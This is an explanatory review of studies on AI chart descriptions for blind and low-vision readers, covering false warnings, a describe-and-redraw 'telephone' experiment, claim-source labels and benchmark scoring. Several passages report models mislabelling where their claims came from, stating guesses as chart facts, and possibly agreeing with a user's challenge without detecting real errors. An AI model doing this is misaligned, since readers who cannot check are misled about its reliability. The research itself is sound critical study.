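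False alarms were common. Across the 285 corrected charts, Claude reported 250 misleaders that weren't there, and Gemini reported 625, or more than two per chart. The most frequent false alarm across the three models was that text or graphics were too small to read. A sighted reader can dismiss this at a glance, and a screen-reader user has no use for it. But Gemini also often wrongly reported unsuitable axis ranges. A screen-reader user can't check such a warning by looking at the axis, and may start to distrust a sound chart or ignore warnings altogether.

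These results seem to conflict with the near-perfect score that Das and Mueller reported for MisVisFix. The two tests used different charts and models, and the MisVisFix prompt gives its models step-by-step instructions for examining the chart. Seto and colleagues deliberately left out such instructions because ordinary users wouldn't know to provide them. The maker of a description tool could include them in its prompt, so tools for BLV readers may be able to achieve the higher score too.

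Seto and colleagues left out the missing-data charts because they didn't consider them misleading without the questions that came with them. A map with blank areas may be sound until someone asks for a total. The same gap can therefore be harmless or serious depending on what the reader wants to know, which the model can't predict when it writes a description. Mentioning the gap every time would be safer than trying to judge whether it misleads.

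### Answering when asked and volunteering

All of these tests give the model a question or a task, whereas a request for a description leaves the model to choose what to mention. A model that would answer "15,000" if asked where the home-sales axis starts may still omit this from its description, so a high score on these tests doesn't show that a model's descriptions will mention misleading features.

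No published study appears to have counted how often models mention a truncated axis or a data gap in free-form descriptions. Mahbub and colleagues' chart pairs would suit such a count, because a reader can't tell which chart they have if a model describes both the same way. In that study's extraction step, models often noted truncated and inverted axes without being told that a chart might mislead. But the researchers don't say how often, and the form the models filled in had a field for warnings. An ordinary request for alt text has no such field, though a developer could add one.

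Oamen, Osei and colleagues (2026) studied a related problem, unreadable labels, in *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* They blurred a label on each of 228 charts from scientific papers, choosing labels that nobody could work out from the rest of the chart. They then asked eight models for a description and, separately, asked them directly about the blurred label. They recorded how often a model acknowledged that it couldn't read the label.

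| Model | In a description | When asked directly |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59% | 71% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 8% |

When asked directly, the other six models each acknowledged the problem in no more than 19% of cases. In one chart, GPT-5.2 gave the blurred label "Academic Funding" as "Customer Support", a category that didn't appear in the chart.

GPT-5.2 also wrote the best descriptions of the unblurred charts, with an average quality score of 91.6 out of 100, slightly ahead of Gemini's 90.2. So how well a model describes clear charts is a poor guide to whether it will report that it can't read something.

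A direct question brought out information that Gemini's descriptions left out, but GPT-5.2 disclosed less when asked directly. Oamen and colleagues suggest that a direct question pushes models toward a definite answer. A blurred label isn't a misleader, and asking where an axis starts should work better because the answer is usually printed on the chart. The library chart is closer to the blurred label because the information isn't in the image and the model would have to report that it's missing.

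Questions can also contain a false assumption. For example, Oamen and colleagues asked how some results compared with a benchmark line that the chart didn't have. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means a model always rejected the assumption, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.88 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.77. Both scored higher, at 0.95 and 0.92, when a question asked for information the chart didn't contain. A question about library visits in 2019 also contains a false assumption, which may be harder to reject than an imaginary benchmark line because the chart does have a line above that year.

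There also appear to be no published tests of BLV readers with misleading charts, and no results on misleading charts for models released since summer 2026. Newer models may do better, but Seto and colleagues' results give reason not to assume so just because they score higher on ordinary charts.

### ChartChecker and what a screen-reader version would need

*ChartChecker* (Biselli, Hartwig and colleagues, 2025) describes a browser extension that checks line and bar charts for misleading features, so readers depend somewhat less on their own suspicion. The user right-clicks on an image of a chart, and the extension extracts the data and checks for seven features: a truncated vertical axis, an inverted vertical axis, a misleading shape, multiple axes, an uneven scale, irregular tick marks and missing labels. It uses neural networks and text recognition to read the chart and fixed rules to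 detect the features, rather than a vision-language model.

The tool then shows the original chart next to a redrawn "recommended" one and lists its findings. For a truncated price axis, it displays "The lowest value is 2.5 instead of 0" and explains that differences may look larger than they are. Like the warning suggested earlier for the home-sales chart, this message gives both the fact and its consequence.

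Fifteen people thought aloud while using ChartChecker on seven charts, two of which had no misleading features. The researchers recorded 50 cases in which a participant's understanding of a chart improved, 15 in which it stayed the same and eight in which it got worse. In 28 cases, the tool cleared up a misunderstanding. Five times, a participant recognized a feature in a new chart that the tool had pointed out in an earlier one. The study had no comparison group, and participants judged for themselves whether their understanding had improved.

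These results also depend on data the researchers had loaded in advance. In their technical tests, text recognition read the labels on the vertical axis correctly only 36% of the time, and a tool needs those labels to tell reliably where the axis starts. A current vision-language model would probably read them better, but it might also raise false alarms like those Seto and colleagues found.

Much of the benefit came from comparing the original and redrawn charts by eye. One participant said that a party's lead no longer looked so huge in the redrawn version. The comparison also helped two participants notice small errors in the data the tool had extracted, and they lost trust in the tool. A screen-reader user would get the list of warnings but could not compare the charts or catch such errors, so a version for screen readers would need more than labeled buttons.

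It would first have to start without the user right-clicking on a suspicious image. Blind participants in *SeeChart* (2023), a study of another chart tool, wanted to be told when a page contains a chart and to use keyboard commands similar to those they already knew. The checks could run as soon as the screen reader reaches a chart, and any warning could come before the description.

The visual comparison could be expressed as two numbers, the difference between the bars as drawn and the difference in the data. The wording would have to be simple, since some of the 15 participants didn't understand "linear" and one of them gave up on the explanation.

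The tool should also report what it was able to check. If it reports no problems, a listener can't tell whether the axis starts at zero or the software failed to read the labels. Messages such as "The vertical axis starts at 0" or "I could not read the vertical axis" would make the difference clear. Several participants mistook ChartChecker's list of all detectable features for a list of problems in the chart they were viewing. This mistake would be even easier to make by ear, so a screen-reader version should clearly separate the two lists.

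Readers would also need a way to look up the details. In a tree like the one Zong and colleagues proposed, the warning about a truncated axis could appear at the top and again in the branch for that axis, beside the affected values. A table could give the extracted data, though the *SeeChart* participants found it hard to keep track of cells and columns. If the tool extracted the data from the image, it should label them that way, because the tree and the table would repeat any extraction errors.

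None of ChartChecker's seven checks tests for missing data. The library chart might still trigger a warning if 2016, 2017, 2021 and 2022 are evenly spaced, because the tool compares the distances between axis labels. If the chart leaves the correct space for the three missing years, the spacing is regular and the tool would give no warning.

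## The telephone experiment: one chart described and redrawn by ChatGPT and Claude

ChartChecker's users noticed errors by comparing an original chart with a redrawn one. In a short workshop paper, Elavsky and Xiong Bearfield (2025) used redrawn charts to examine AI descriptions. A model described a chart, drew a new one from the description alone, described the new chart, and so on, as in the children's game of telephone. If a description omits a detail, the next drawing can include it only by chance.

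### The chart and the procedure

Elavsky had posted the chart, "Money Lost Each Year to Theft", on Reddit in 2017. Its bars show how many billions of dollars people in the US lose to robbery, auto theft, burglary, larceny (other stealing, such as shoplifting) and wage theft, in which employers withhold pay they owe. The bars grow downward. The wage-theft bar is red and labeled ">19", a minimum rather than an exact value. According to a note on the chart, wage theft exceeds all other property crimes combined. The source line reads "FBI, EPF", a misprint for EPI, the Economic Policy Institute.

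The researchers ran the experiment once with GPT-4o in ChatGPT and once with Claude Sonnet 4. They uploaded the chart and asked, "can you describe this?" They then pasted the answer into a new chat, where the model had only the text, and asked for a chart based on it. Repeating these steps gave them three descriptions and two redrawn charts per model. Finally, they asked each model what its description had missed, had it try to recreate the original, and requested a version for a blind user.

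Elavsky and Xiong Bearfield offer the experiment as a provocation. They used a single chart without a controlled design and didn't measure how often errors occur, so another run might go differently. The chart is also easier to read than many, because every bar is labeled with its value.

A larger test suggests that some loss is normal. In *The Describe-Then-Generate Bottleneck*, Kodathala and Vunnam (2025) produced 150 image pairs by having a model describe an image, then generating a new one from the text. They found substantial perceptual degradation in 99.3% of the samples and significant structural loss in 91.5%. But their measures compare how images look, so a redrawn chart with new colors and a different layout could score badly even if every number were right. The telephone transcripts show which facts were preserved, though only for one chart.

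### What changed from one description to the next

| Detail | Original chart | ChatGPT's three descriptions | Claude's three descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the bars | Downward | Never mentioned | Never mentioned |
| Wage theft, in billions | >19 | >19, then 19.10 twice | Over 19, then 19.0, then 19 |
| Larceny, burglary, auto theft, robbery | 5.3, 4.1, 3.8, 0.34 | Unchanged | Unchanged, then 5.5, 4.5, 4, 0.5 |
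| Source | FBI, EPF | FBI and EPF, then none | FBI and Economic Policy Institute throughout |

Both first descriptions correctly gave all five values, including that 19 was a minimum. But neither correctly conveyed the direction of the bars. ChatGPT called the wage-theft bar "much taller", and Claude didn't mention bars at all. Going by blind readers' rankings in *Accessible Visualization via Natural Language Descriptions*, this is a minor loss. It would matter mainly to a reader discussing the chart with someone who can see it.

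The change from ">19" to 19.10 is worse, because it turns a minimum into a figure that sounds exact to the nearest ten million dollars. The real amount could be 20 or 30 billion. A listener has no reason to doubt the extra digits, and checking that 19.10 exceeds the other four values combined won't reveal the error.

Claude's later descriptions contain errors that a listener could catch with arithmetic. In the second, Claude wrote that wage theft is "more than triple" the other crimes combined, and then that it exceeds them by more than 40%. Only the 40% figure fits the values of 19.0 and 13.5 billion. In the third description, the four smaller values are the original ones rounded up to the next half billion. They add up to 14.5 billion, but Claude still gave the total as 13.5 billion. It's unclear whether Claude drew the bars at the new heights or misread them. Someone who heard only this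 description could tell that something was wrong, but not which number to correct.

Comments from the descriptions also appeared in the redrawn charts. Claude's first description called the difference "a striking disparity". One of Claude's redrawn charts then had a new title about wage theft "vs Traditional Property Crimes" and a subtitle about a "stark disparity". The original title named neither side of the comparison. An accurate description of the redrawn chart could include this wording, and the reader would mistake Claude's opinion for the original author's.

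The paper reports that both models corrected "EPF" immediately, but the transcripts in its appendix don't support this. ChatGPT's first description repeats "EPF". Claude's gives the right name, Economic Policy Institute, followed by the wrong abbreviation in brackets. Even a full correction would hide the published chart's mistake from the reader unless the model mentioned it.

### Asking the model what it missed

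When the researchers told ChatGPT that its description was inaccurate and asked what was missing, it replied that the bars extend downward. So it could get this from the image but hadn't mentioned it until asked. It also said it had failed to describe wage theft as the only red bar, although all three of its descriptions mention the red bar. Asked the same question, Claude described bars sitting on top of one another like building blocks and still didn't mention that they extend downward.

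The researchers then returned to Claude's first description and questioned it as a blind user might. After the first challenge, Claude replied that the wage-theft bar extends beyond the visible chart, and its new description said the bar was cut off at the top of the image. That can't be right, because the bar grows downward. When the researchers said that errors remained, Claude dropped the claim. When they said so again, it asked them to point out the errors, and they answered that they were blind and couldn't.

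Claude then offered to separate what it was confident about from what it was not. It listed the title, the five values, the note and the source as certain. The uncertain items included the colors, the proportions and even whether this was a bar chart. This answer was useful because the values and the note were right and the errors had been about the drawing. But among the certain items Claude gave the source as "FBI, EPI", which doesn't match the chart, and it never mentioned the downward bars in the conversation.

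The researchers had to challenge Claude several times to get this list, and most readers wouldn't keep insisting on errors they had no reason to suspect. The researchers also never challenged a correct description, so the transcripts can't show whether Claude detected its errors or merely agreed with the user. Telling the model "that's wrong, try again" is therefore a poor test for a BLV reader, who can't tell from the reply whether the model has corrected a mistake or invented a new detail.

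### The version for a blind user

Last, the researchers asked both models to write a description for a blind user. They report that both left out significant information and cited brevity as best practice. Neither final description in the appendix mentions the red bar or the direction of the bars. The request partly explains this, since it asked for "non-visual terms", which a model could take as an instruction to leave out the design.

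Brevity is a weaker explanation, because ChatGPT's text has about 75 words but Claude's has about 160, enough to say twice that wage theft exceeds the other crimes combined and to calculate wage theft's share of the total. Both texts also turn the misprint into an organization, the "Economic Policy Foundation", even though Claude had named the right one earlier. The texts meant for the reader least able to check them therefore contained a source error that none of the earlier descriptions had.

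Models may have learned to favor short descriptions from accessibility advice. CSUN, a California university, found the first outputs of Copilot and ChatGPT too detailed and recommends asking for "a concise description". But a concise description can still include all the data. CSUN's own example, which describes a bar chart of accessibility scores, combines one short sentence with a list of all 11 values.

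### Verification disability and compelled reliance

Elavsky and Xiong Bearfield use the term "verification disability" for cases where a system gives a person no adequate way to check its output. The term draws on the social model of disability, which locates disability in how people build things rather than in a person's body. A blind reader can find out that 19.10 is wrong from an accessible data table, but not from the description alone. Researchers with and without disabilities had already raised concerns about verifiability in *An Autoethnographic Case Study of Generative Artificial Intelligence's Utility for Accessibility* (2023).

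The two researchers distinguish compelled reliance, where a reader has no reasonable alternative to the model, from trust that a system has earned. Someone may use AI descriptions every day while doubting many of them, so frequent use doesn't show that people consider the model reliable.

Offering a way to check won't always solve the problem. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026), a paper on blind people who make 3D models, notes that the means of checking is often inaccessible too. For example, a website might publish a chart's data in a table that a screen reader can't navigate.

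### Is a mostly correct model the most dangerous kind?

According to Elavsky and Xiong Bearfield, relying on a model is most dangerous when it is mostly right. People would soon ignore a model that was usually wrong, but they are better off believing one that is usually right than distrusting everything it says, so they accept its errors too.

Simple arithmetic can test this. Suppose a reader gains *b* from acting on a correct description, loses *c* from acting on a wrong one, and gains or loses nothing without a description. If a share *p* of the descriptions is correct, believing all of them is better than ignoring all of them when

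$$p\,b > (1-p)\,c$$

Suppose a correct description is worth 1 point and a wrong one costs 5. For 100 descriptions, the results are as follows.

| Correct descriptions | Gained | Lost | Result of believing all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 70 | 150 | −80 |
| 85 | 85 | 75 | +10 |
| 99 | 99 | 5 | +94 |

A sensible reader ignores the first model and so loses nothing. The second is just worth using, but its errors lose the reader 75 points. The argument therefore holds for a model that is barely good enough to use. It doesn't show that danger keeps rising with accuracy, because the third model's errors lose the reader only 5 points.

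A description that is "mostly right" can also be less useful than it sounds. In *Chart-Supported or Model-Supplied?*, 77.5% of the numbers that three models presented as directly supported matched the reference data. At that rate, believing every number does more good than harm only if a wrong number does less than about 3.4 times as much harm as a right one does good.

Greater accuracy could still increase the danger if it made people less careful. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular AI users, one of whom said they no longer checked a system once it was "doing a good job". They then gave 36 people programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes introduced a defect. Participants readily spotted defects that caused a visible failure, but often missed silent ones while feeling highly confident. An axis missing from a chart description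 is also a silent defect, but these participants could have inspected the code, whereas a BLV reader often has no way to check the description. The study suggests that giving people a way to check won't help much unless something prompts them to use it.

The calculation also assumes that readers know how accurate the model is. A reader who believes that 99 of 100 descriptions are right, when only 80 are, expects to gain 94 points but loses 20. Sighted users can correct such a belief as they notice errors, but BLV readers discover few omissions, so they will probably overestimate the model's accuracy. This problem is a stronger reason for concern than the original argument, and it applies to models of any accuracy.

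Checking is a third option, besides believing every description or none. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) gives its simulated users three options for each task: solve it alone, accept the AI's answer, or use the AI and verify it. If each check deducts half a point and catches every error, checking all 100 descriptions from the 85% model yields 35 points, compared with 10 for believing them all. When a chart exists only as an image, a BLV reader can't work alone and may have no way to verify the description, which leaves accepting it or doing without it.

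Many blind users do something in between. Participants in *Say It My Way* (2026) were content with quick answers when little was at stake, but for medication labels or medical reports they wanted a sighted person's confirmation or answers from several AI tools. Similarly, the 19 blind and low-vision users in *More Than Just Access* (Dey, Saifuzzaman and Akter, 2026) turned to people for financial and medical matters. But Dey and colleagues point out that users must then spot failures themselves and know in advance which questions will matter. For example, someone who looks up a chart out of curiosity may quote it at work a week later.

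Advice to be skeptical doesn't solve this either. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates how often people follow an AI from how well they can tell good advice from bad. Skepticism changes the first, but a reader who can't identify the wrong descriptions will reject correct ones as well. The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment with 400 people that tested a standing disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and answers that only implied their conclusion. Each reduced overreliance in at least some settings, but they generally failed to make people rely on the AI more appropriately.

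### Doing without the model

Elavsky and Xiong Bearfield advise BLV users to remain skeptical and to look for the description by the chart's author, who bears the most responsibility for telling the truth. Users can also turn to a data table or sonification, or ask a friend or colleague. The researchers note that image files don't reliably keep their descriptions, so people keep writing new ones as a chart moves around the web. The original description may therefore be the best one available, even if a copy of the chart has newer alt text.

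They suggest that authors sometimes write the description themselves instead of using a model. An author who does this learns how to describe charts and can explain why the chart was worth making, which a model can't know. For example, the maker of the theft chart could have corrected "EPF" and explained what ">19" means. But nobody had noticed the misprint before publication, and an author who misses an error in the chart will probably repeat it in the description.

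The main difficulty with "use the author's version" is that so few authors write descriptions. If a chart has no description and no table, that advice leaves the reader with nothing. Existing descriptions may also be poor. A blind journalist's paper for the Reuters Institute (2023) cites research that found the alt text of online charts frequently uninformative or even wrong. *Beyond Alt Text* (2025), from the American Foundation for the Blind, notes that platforms from Facebook to Microsoft Office now generate alt text, which promises to cover more content with less work. A List Apart, a web design magazine, says that using AI to ask questions about a chart could be "revolutionary" for blind people, but it sets aside the problem of invented answers.

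Asking a person also has drawbacks. Participants told Dey and colleagues that AI gave them more independence and spared family and friends many routine requests. Some questions are also ones they would rather not ask anyone they know. People would lose these benefits if they had to go back to asking a colleague about every chart, and the colleague may be unavailable or overlook a truncated axis too.

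*Ten simple rules for non-visual, reproducible and accessible bioinformatics*, by a blind bioinformatician and her coauthors, treats AI descriptions as a "first-pass aid" when the underlying code and records are missing. It suggests comparing several models' outputs and asking colleagues. This seems the most practical advice for an old image, as long as the reader remembers that several models can make the same error. The author of a new chart has the data and can do better than an AI description.

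Elavsky has since worked on making that easier. *Skeleton* (Elavsky, Nnadozie and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that shows sighted authors the structure a screen-reader user will move through and the text the screen reader will announce. All eight chart makers who tried it revised their designs, spending the largest share of their time on the labels. Five also wanted to simplify the chart itself. That fits the claim that authors learn something by doing the work. But Elavsky and colleagues haven't tested the resulting designs with blind readers, and the prototype can't yet export them for use on a website.

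### Who is responsible for a wrong description

When a friend misreads a chart, the listener knows whom to ask and can have them look again. Dey and colleagues add that a person may also express doubt, while an AI system can state an error as confidently as a correct answer.

Elavsky and Xiong Bearfield argue that using a model spreads responsibility so thin that it becomes unclear who is at fault. For example, the misprint was in Elavsky's chart, but two companies' models expanded it into "Economic Policy Foundation." If a website used one of these descriptions as alt text, its owner would have published the error, possibly through a third company's tool, and each party could reasonably blame another.

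The researchers want companies to support users with disabilities who seek redress when a system fails, and to be open about the risks. Such support would help a reader who looks for the Economic Policy Foundation and can't find it. It would do little for a reader who believes the 19.10 figure, because people don't report errors they haven't noticed. To catch those errors, someone who can see the chart or has its data would need to check descriptions without waiting for a complaint.

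## Labelling each claim by its source: a test of 1,224 chart descriptions

A description tool could help readers decide what to check by marking where each claim came from. If a description says that library visits rose because the library moved to a bigger building, a label could show whether that reason came from the chart or from the model's general knowledge. *Chart-Supported or Model-Supplied?*, a July 2026 study from the University of Utah, tested this by having three models label the source of every claim in their own chart descriptions.

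### Three labels and four conditions

The models were GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Llama 4 Scout. The examples below are reworded claims that these models made about a bar chart of people's social and economic worries.

| Label | Basis of the claim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| DIRECT | The supplied material states it | Finding a job is the top concern, at 63%. |
| DERIVED | The model calculated it, compared values or read it off the image | The shares add up to 268%, so people could probably choose several answers. |
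| SPECULATIVE | The model's general knowledge | Politicians may need to create jobs. |

For claims labelled DERIVED or SPECULATIVE, the model also had to name the calculation or the field of knowledge. Llama often wrote only "general knowledge", which gives a reader nothing to look up. The definitions overlap, because the prompt defines anything "directly calculable" as DIRECT but puts calculations under DERIVED. The researchers did not check whether the models chose the right labels.

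The 102 charts came from four collections, each with different material besides the images. The researchers call this material "accessible chart context". The 42 charts from Our World in Data had a data table and a text by experts, and the 30 from VisText had tables, captions and a machine-readable description of the drawing. The 20 from the dataset by Chintalapati and colleagues had only their authors' alt text. The last ten, from the gallery of Olli, the program that builds VizAbility's text tree, had both the tree and the chart specification.

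Each model described each chart four times, once from the image and the context, once from the context alone, once from the image alone, and once from the image with a statement that context existed but had been withheld. This produced 1,224 descriptions with 17,755 labels, or about 15 per description.

### More DIRECT labels, but not always better numbers

The table shows the change in results between conditions, in percentage points. Numeric agreement is the share of numbers in DIRECT claims that match the chart's reference data.

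| Change | Gemini | GPT | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Context added to the image** | | | |
| DIRECT share | +10.4 (7.5 to 13.3) | +6.9 (4.5 to 9.3) | +1.4 (−2.1 to 5.1) |
| Numeric agreement | +1.7 (−3.8 to 6.9) | +4.5 (0.1 to 9.2) | +6.6 (1.1 to 12.3) |
| **Image added to the context** | | | |
| Numeric agreement | −4.8 (−9.0 to −1.1) | +0.4 (−3.9 to 4.7) | −0.2 (−4.9 to 4.9) |
| **Model told that context was withheld** | | | |
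| DIRECT share | +5.5 (3.6 to 7.4) | +3.5 (1.2 to 6.0) | −4.5 (−7.9 to −1.0) |
| SPECULATIVE share | +1.1 (−1.0 to 3.2) | −0.4 (−2.3 to 1.5) | +2.7 (−0.3 to 5.7) |
| Numeric agreement | +1.8 (−1.1 to 4.9) | −1.2 (−4.5 to 2.4) | +1.3 (−2.9 to 5.4) |

The brackets show 95% intervals, which the researchers got by recalculating each average for 10,000 random resamples of the charts. If an interval includes zero, the direction of the change is uncertain. The researchers picked the charts by hand, so the intervals describe this collection and not charts in general.

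Context helped the models unevenly. With it, Gemini labeled many more claims DIRECT, but its numbers didn't clearly become more accurate. Llama's numbers did, with no clear change in its labels. So a listener can't assume that a description full of DIRECT labels has accurate numbers. Adding the image to the context didn't clearly make any model's numbers more accurate, and it made Gemini's less accurate.

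Telling the models about withheld context did not consistently make them hedge more, decline to answer more often or ask for the missing information. Gemini and GPT labeled more claims DIRECT, although they had the same image as before. They also rated their information as more adequate, with GPT's average rising from 1.83 to 2.86 out of 5.

The printed prompts may explain the higher ratings. The image-only prompt marked each missing item as "not provided" and included an instruction to treat it as absent. The withheld-context prompt also indicated that something was missing, but it had no such list. Someone who uploads a screenshot usually gives no notice that anything is missing, and the study doesn't show how cautious the models would be then.

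Each description also had a section on the data's real-world significance, where the models labeled 73.9% of their claims SPECULATIVE, compared with 13.8% in the section on what the chart is and who made it. The high share is unsurprising because the prompt asked who is affected and what would happen if the trend continued, which few charts can answer. It stayed high even when the models had both the image and the context. Most blind readers in the MIT study didn't want outside context (L4) in a description, and a label would at least let a screen-reader user skip it.

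### Labels that name the wrong source

The study's supplement includes the models' full descriptions of four charts. One of these charts, an area chart from the Olli gallery, shows US unemployment from 2000 to 2010. It has no title, and its axes are labeled only "date (year-month)" and "count". Given only the image, GPT reported that it couldn't tell what the count referred to. Llama suggested that the late rise fitted the spread of social media and labeled the guess SPECULATIVE.

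Gemini correctly described the chart as showing unemployment, probably because its training data included this widely used sample dataset. But it labeled the claim DERIVED and gave the axis labels as its source, although they don't mention unemployment. When told about the withheld context, Gemini again identified the subject as unemployment, but labeled the claim SPECULATIVE and named a dataset recalled from training. A reader who trusted the first label would believe that the subject was written on the chart.

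A DIRECT label can also accompany a false statement about the drawing. Llama and Gemini, working from the image, said the vertical axis runs from 0 to 16,000. GPT, working from the context alone, said it runs from 4,786 to 15,125. All three labeled their answers DIRECT. GPT's figures are the lowest and highest values in the data, which Olli's text tree gives as the range of the axis. Gemini gave the same range even when it had both the image and the context. A listener would conclude from that range that the axis is truncated, when it starts at zero.

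This matters for the idea of using a text tree to warn readers. If a tree handled the home-sales chart the same way, it would list the axis as starting at 15,509, the lower sales figure, instead of 15,000. A program that checks for truncated axes needs the drawn axis's starting value, which it can't infer from the range of the data.

The context supplied with an image can describe a different chart. An Our World in Data image shows female death rates from 1933 to 2023 for the world, India, the United States and Japan. The table that came with it listed 2023 figures for many countries and broke off after Benin. Gemini relied on the table, wrote that the chart displays 2023 rates for countries "ranging alphabetically from Afghanistan to Benin", and labeled this DIRECT. GPT at least mentioned that the table was incomplete. The death rates were right, but a BLV reader who brought up Benin would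 confuse a sighted colleague, because the chart has no line for Benin.

### What counts as a matching number

For 76 of the 102 charts, the researchers had reference data that a program could read. The program extracted 4,210 numbers from DIRECT claims and found a match for 3,264 of them, or 77.5%. Agreement was 79.7% for Gemini, 79.0% for GPT and 71.3% for Llama. A number *y* in a description matches a reference value *x* if

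$$|y-x| \le \max(0.5,\; 0.02\,|x|)$$

The difference may be up to 2% of the reference value or 0.5, whichever is larger. For 15,509 home sales, 2% is about 310, so any figure from roughly 15,200 to 15,800 passes.

The program compares numbers without the words around them, so it can't detect when a minimum has become an exact amount. In the telephone experiment in *Playing telephone with generative models* (2025), the theft chart gave wage theft as ">19" billion dollars, and a model later turned this into 19.10. If the reference data store the value as 19, then 19.10 passes because the difference of 0.1 is within the permitted 0.5. "Exactly 19" and "at least 19" also pass.

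The allowance of 0.5 is far too large for shares stored as numbers between 0 and 1. In the chart of people's worries, finding a job is 0.63 and the environment is 0.37, so almost any share would match one of the values. Given only the image, Llama swapped the two, putting the environment first at around 0.6 and finding a job at around 0.35. It labeled these figures DERIVED, so the audit skipped them, but both would have passed as DIRECT claims. Cutting the allowance to 0.05 wouldn't expose the swap either, because each number is close to the other category's value.

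Units cause a similar problem. Llama wrote that unemployment peaked at "approximately 15,125 individuals" and labeled this DIRECT. The number matches the data, but the chart counts people in thousands, so the real peak was about 15 million.

The formula can also fail to match correct numbers. If the table contains 0.63 and a model writes 63%, the formula finds no match unless the program converts percentages first. "The vertical axis starts at 15,000" could also fail, because 15,000 is 509 below the nearest sales figure and would match only if the reference data included the axis settings. That sentence could therefore lower the score even though it reveals the chart's misleading design. The 22.5% of numbers without a match is therefore not an error rate. The researchers also warn that a match doesn't make the whole claim correct.

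For the library chart, the rule would catch an invented number but miss an omission. The invented figure of 58,000 visitors for 2019 would fail because it is 4,000 away from the nearest real count. But "Visits rose steadily from 52,000 in 2016 to 63,000 in 2022" would score 100%, because every number in it is right. Leaving out the missing years would not lower the score, because the rule checks only the numbers that appear in the description.

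### 342 penguins or 344

The study includes a real chart with missing data, a scatter plot of penguins' flipper length and body mass. The source table has 344 rows, one for each penguin, but the chart has 342 points because two rows lack a value needed for plotting.

| | Adelie | Chinstrap | Gentoo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rows in the table | 152 | 68 | 124 | 344 |
| Points on the chart | 151 | 68 | 123 | 342 |

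GPT, given the image and the context, and Gemini, given only the context, reported the counts in the second row. The researchers use this case to warn that a description can be right about the chart and still look wrong against the source table. Under their own rule it wouldn't look wrong, because a 2% tolerance on 344 is almost 7, so either total would pass, as would 338.

Both totals are correct, 342 for the chart and 344 for the dataset. But a reader who hears only "342 penguins" doesn't learn that any are missing, and one who hears only "344 penguins" will assume the chart shows them all. A full description would state that the chart shows 342 of the 344 penguins and leaves out one Adelie and one Gentoo because their data are incomplete.

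Leaving out two penguins hardly affects the pattern, but leaving out a fifth of the rows, or mostly the heaviest animals, could matter a great deal. A program that has both the table and the chart can compare the number of rows with the number of points and report any difference. A model that has only the image could at best count the points, and could not detect that two rows were left out.

### What the prompt ruled out

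In three of the four conditions, the prompt told the models not to describe visual appearance, including colors, bar heights and line thickness, with the explanation "A blind user does not need to know the bars are blue." A model that followed this instruction would not point out that one home-sales bar looks more than twice as tall as the other. The printed prompt for the withheld-context condition lacks the instruction but asks for the same four sections, none of which covers how the chart is drawn. The study therefore can't show whether these models would point out a misleading design without being asked.

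No BLV readers took part, so it is also unknown whether the labels would help them. Hearing about 15 labels per description could be tiring, and readers who can't check a label have to trust it, just as they have to trust the claim. The researchers suggest linking each claim to its evidence, such as a table row or a sentence in a caption, so that a screen-reader user could open the evidence and compare it with the claim. This would have exposed Gemini's DERIVED label for unemployment, because the axis labels Gemini cited don't contain that word.

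### Scores for whole descriptions

Other researchers score entire descriptions for faithfulness, or how well their claims agree with the chart. In *Do LVLMs Understand Charts?*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) had people check 1,187 captions by six systems, including GPT-4V and Google's Bard, and found at least one factual error in 82% of them. Models have improved since then, but the study's list of errors still shows what such checks cover.

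The list includes wrong values, labels, trends, and magnitudes (such as "sharply" for a gentle change), and claims about things that aren't in the chart. It has no category for omissions. The example chart shows voter turnout by ethnic group and has a note that one year's data for Asian voters are unavailable, but a caption that left out this note could still count as free of errors.

The magnitude category has another weakness, because annotators compare the wording with the chart. An annotator could accept "sharply" if the home-sales bars look that way, even though sales rose by only 5%.

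Huang and colleagues recognized part of the problem in their work on correcting captions. Deleting every word would reduce the error rate to 0%, so they ask for corrections that change as little as possible. This keeps a program from deleting accurate sentences, but it does not reward adding missing ones.

For a newer benchmark, *ChartFI*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2026) collected 896 charts from scientific papers and asked seven models to describe them in at least 150 words. GPT-5.4 scored 95% and Llama 4 Scout 73% on Faithfulness, the share of claims without errors. GPT's 95% and its 79% numeric agreement in the Utah study measure different things. The Utah audit compares single numbers with stored data. In *ChartFI*, another model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) compares whole claims with the image, and in a trial this method found 88% of the errors that people had marked. Neither score falls when a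 description leaves something out.

*ChartFI* does have a score that can penalize omission. Coverage compares the points in a model's description with those in a reference description:

$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{2N}{M+R}$$

Here *M* is the number of points in the model's description, *R* is the number in the reference, and *N* is the number that match. If each has ten points and six match, the score is 0.60. Suppose the model then adds that the axis is truncated. If the reference also mentions this, the score rises to 14/21, or 0.67. Otherwise it falls to 12/21, or 0.57, even though the warning is true and useful.

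The test therefore depends on the reference descriptions, which AI models also wrote. GPT-5.2 described each chart, and Gemini 3 Pro revised the text using passages from the paper. Three of the researchers then checked the claims against the chart and the paper and corrected mistakes. This process removes false statements, but it isn't designed to find omissions, such as a truncated axis that neither model mentioned.

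A third score, Informativeness, is an average that drops with each sentence about an axis. Before an adjustment for each chart, a statement about the chart's construction gets a weight of 1, a statistic gets 6, and a trend or outside context gets 7. Wang and colleagues reason that reading out axis labels repeats what the chart already shows. That makes sense for readers who can see the chart, but their paper opens by calling chart descriptions essential for accessibility. They also cite the MIT study as evidence that both sighted and visually impaired readers prefer added context, but the blind readers in that study ranked it among the least useful content.

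The scoring method in *ChartCap* (2025) comes closer to penalizing omissions without a reference text. A program redraws the chart from the description alone and compares the result with the original, much like the sketching check by Vannini and colleagues. A description that left out a truncated axis would probably lose points. Wang and colleagues object that the method requires details that real descriptions rarely contain. Some of those details matter to a reader who has only the description, although the method may also penalize harmless omissions, such as leaving out colors.

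*Beyond Being Accurate*, the paper on blind people who make 3D models, distinguishes accuracy failures, where a description contains something false, from completeness failures, where it omits details the person needs for a task. Redrawing a chart from its description tests a different kind of completeness, whether the text contains enough to reproduce the picture. A description of the library chart that gave only the four counts would easily pass that test, because the redrawn line would hide the gap too.

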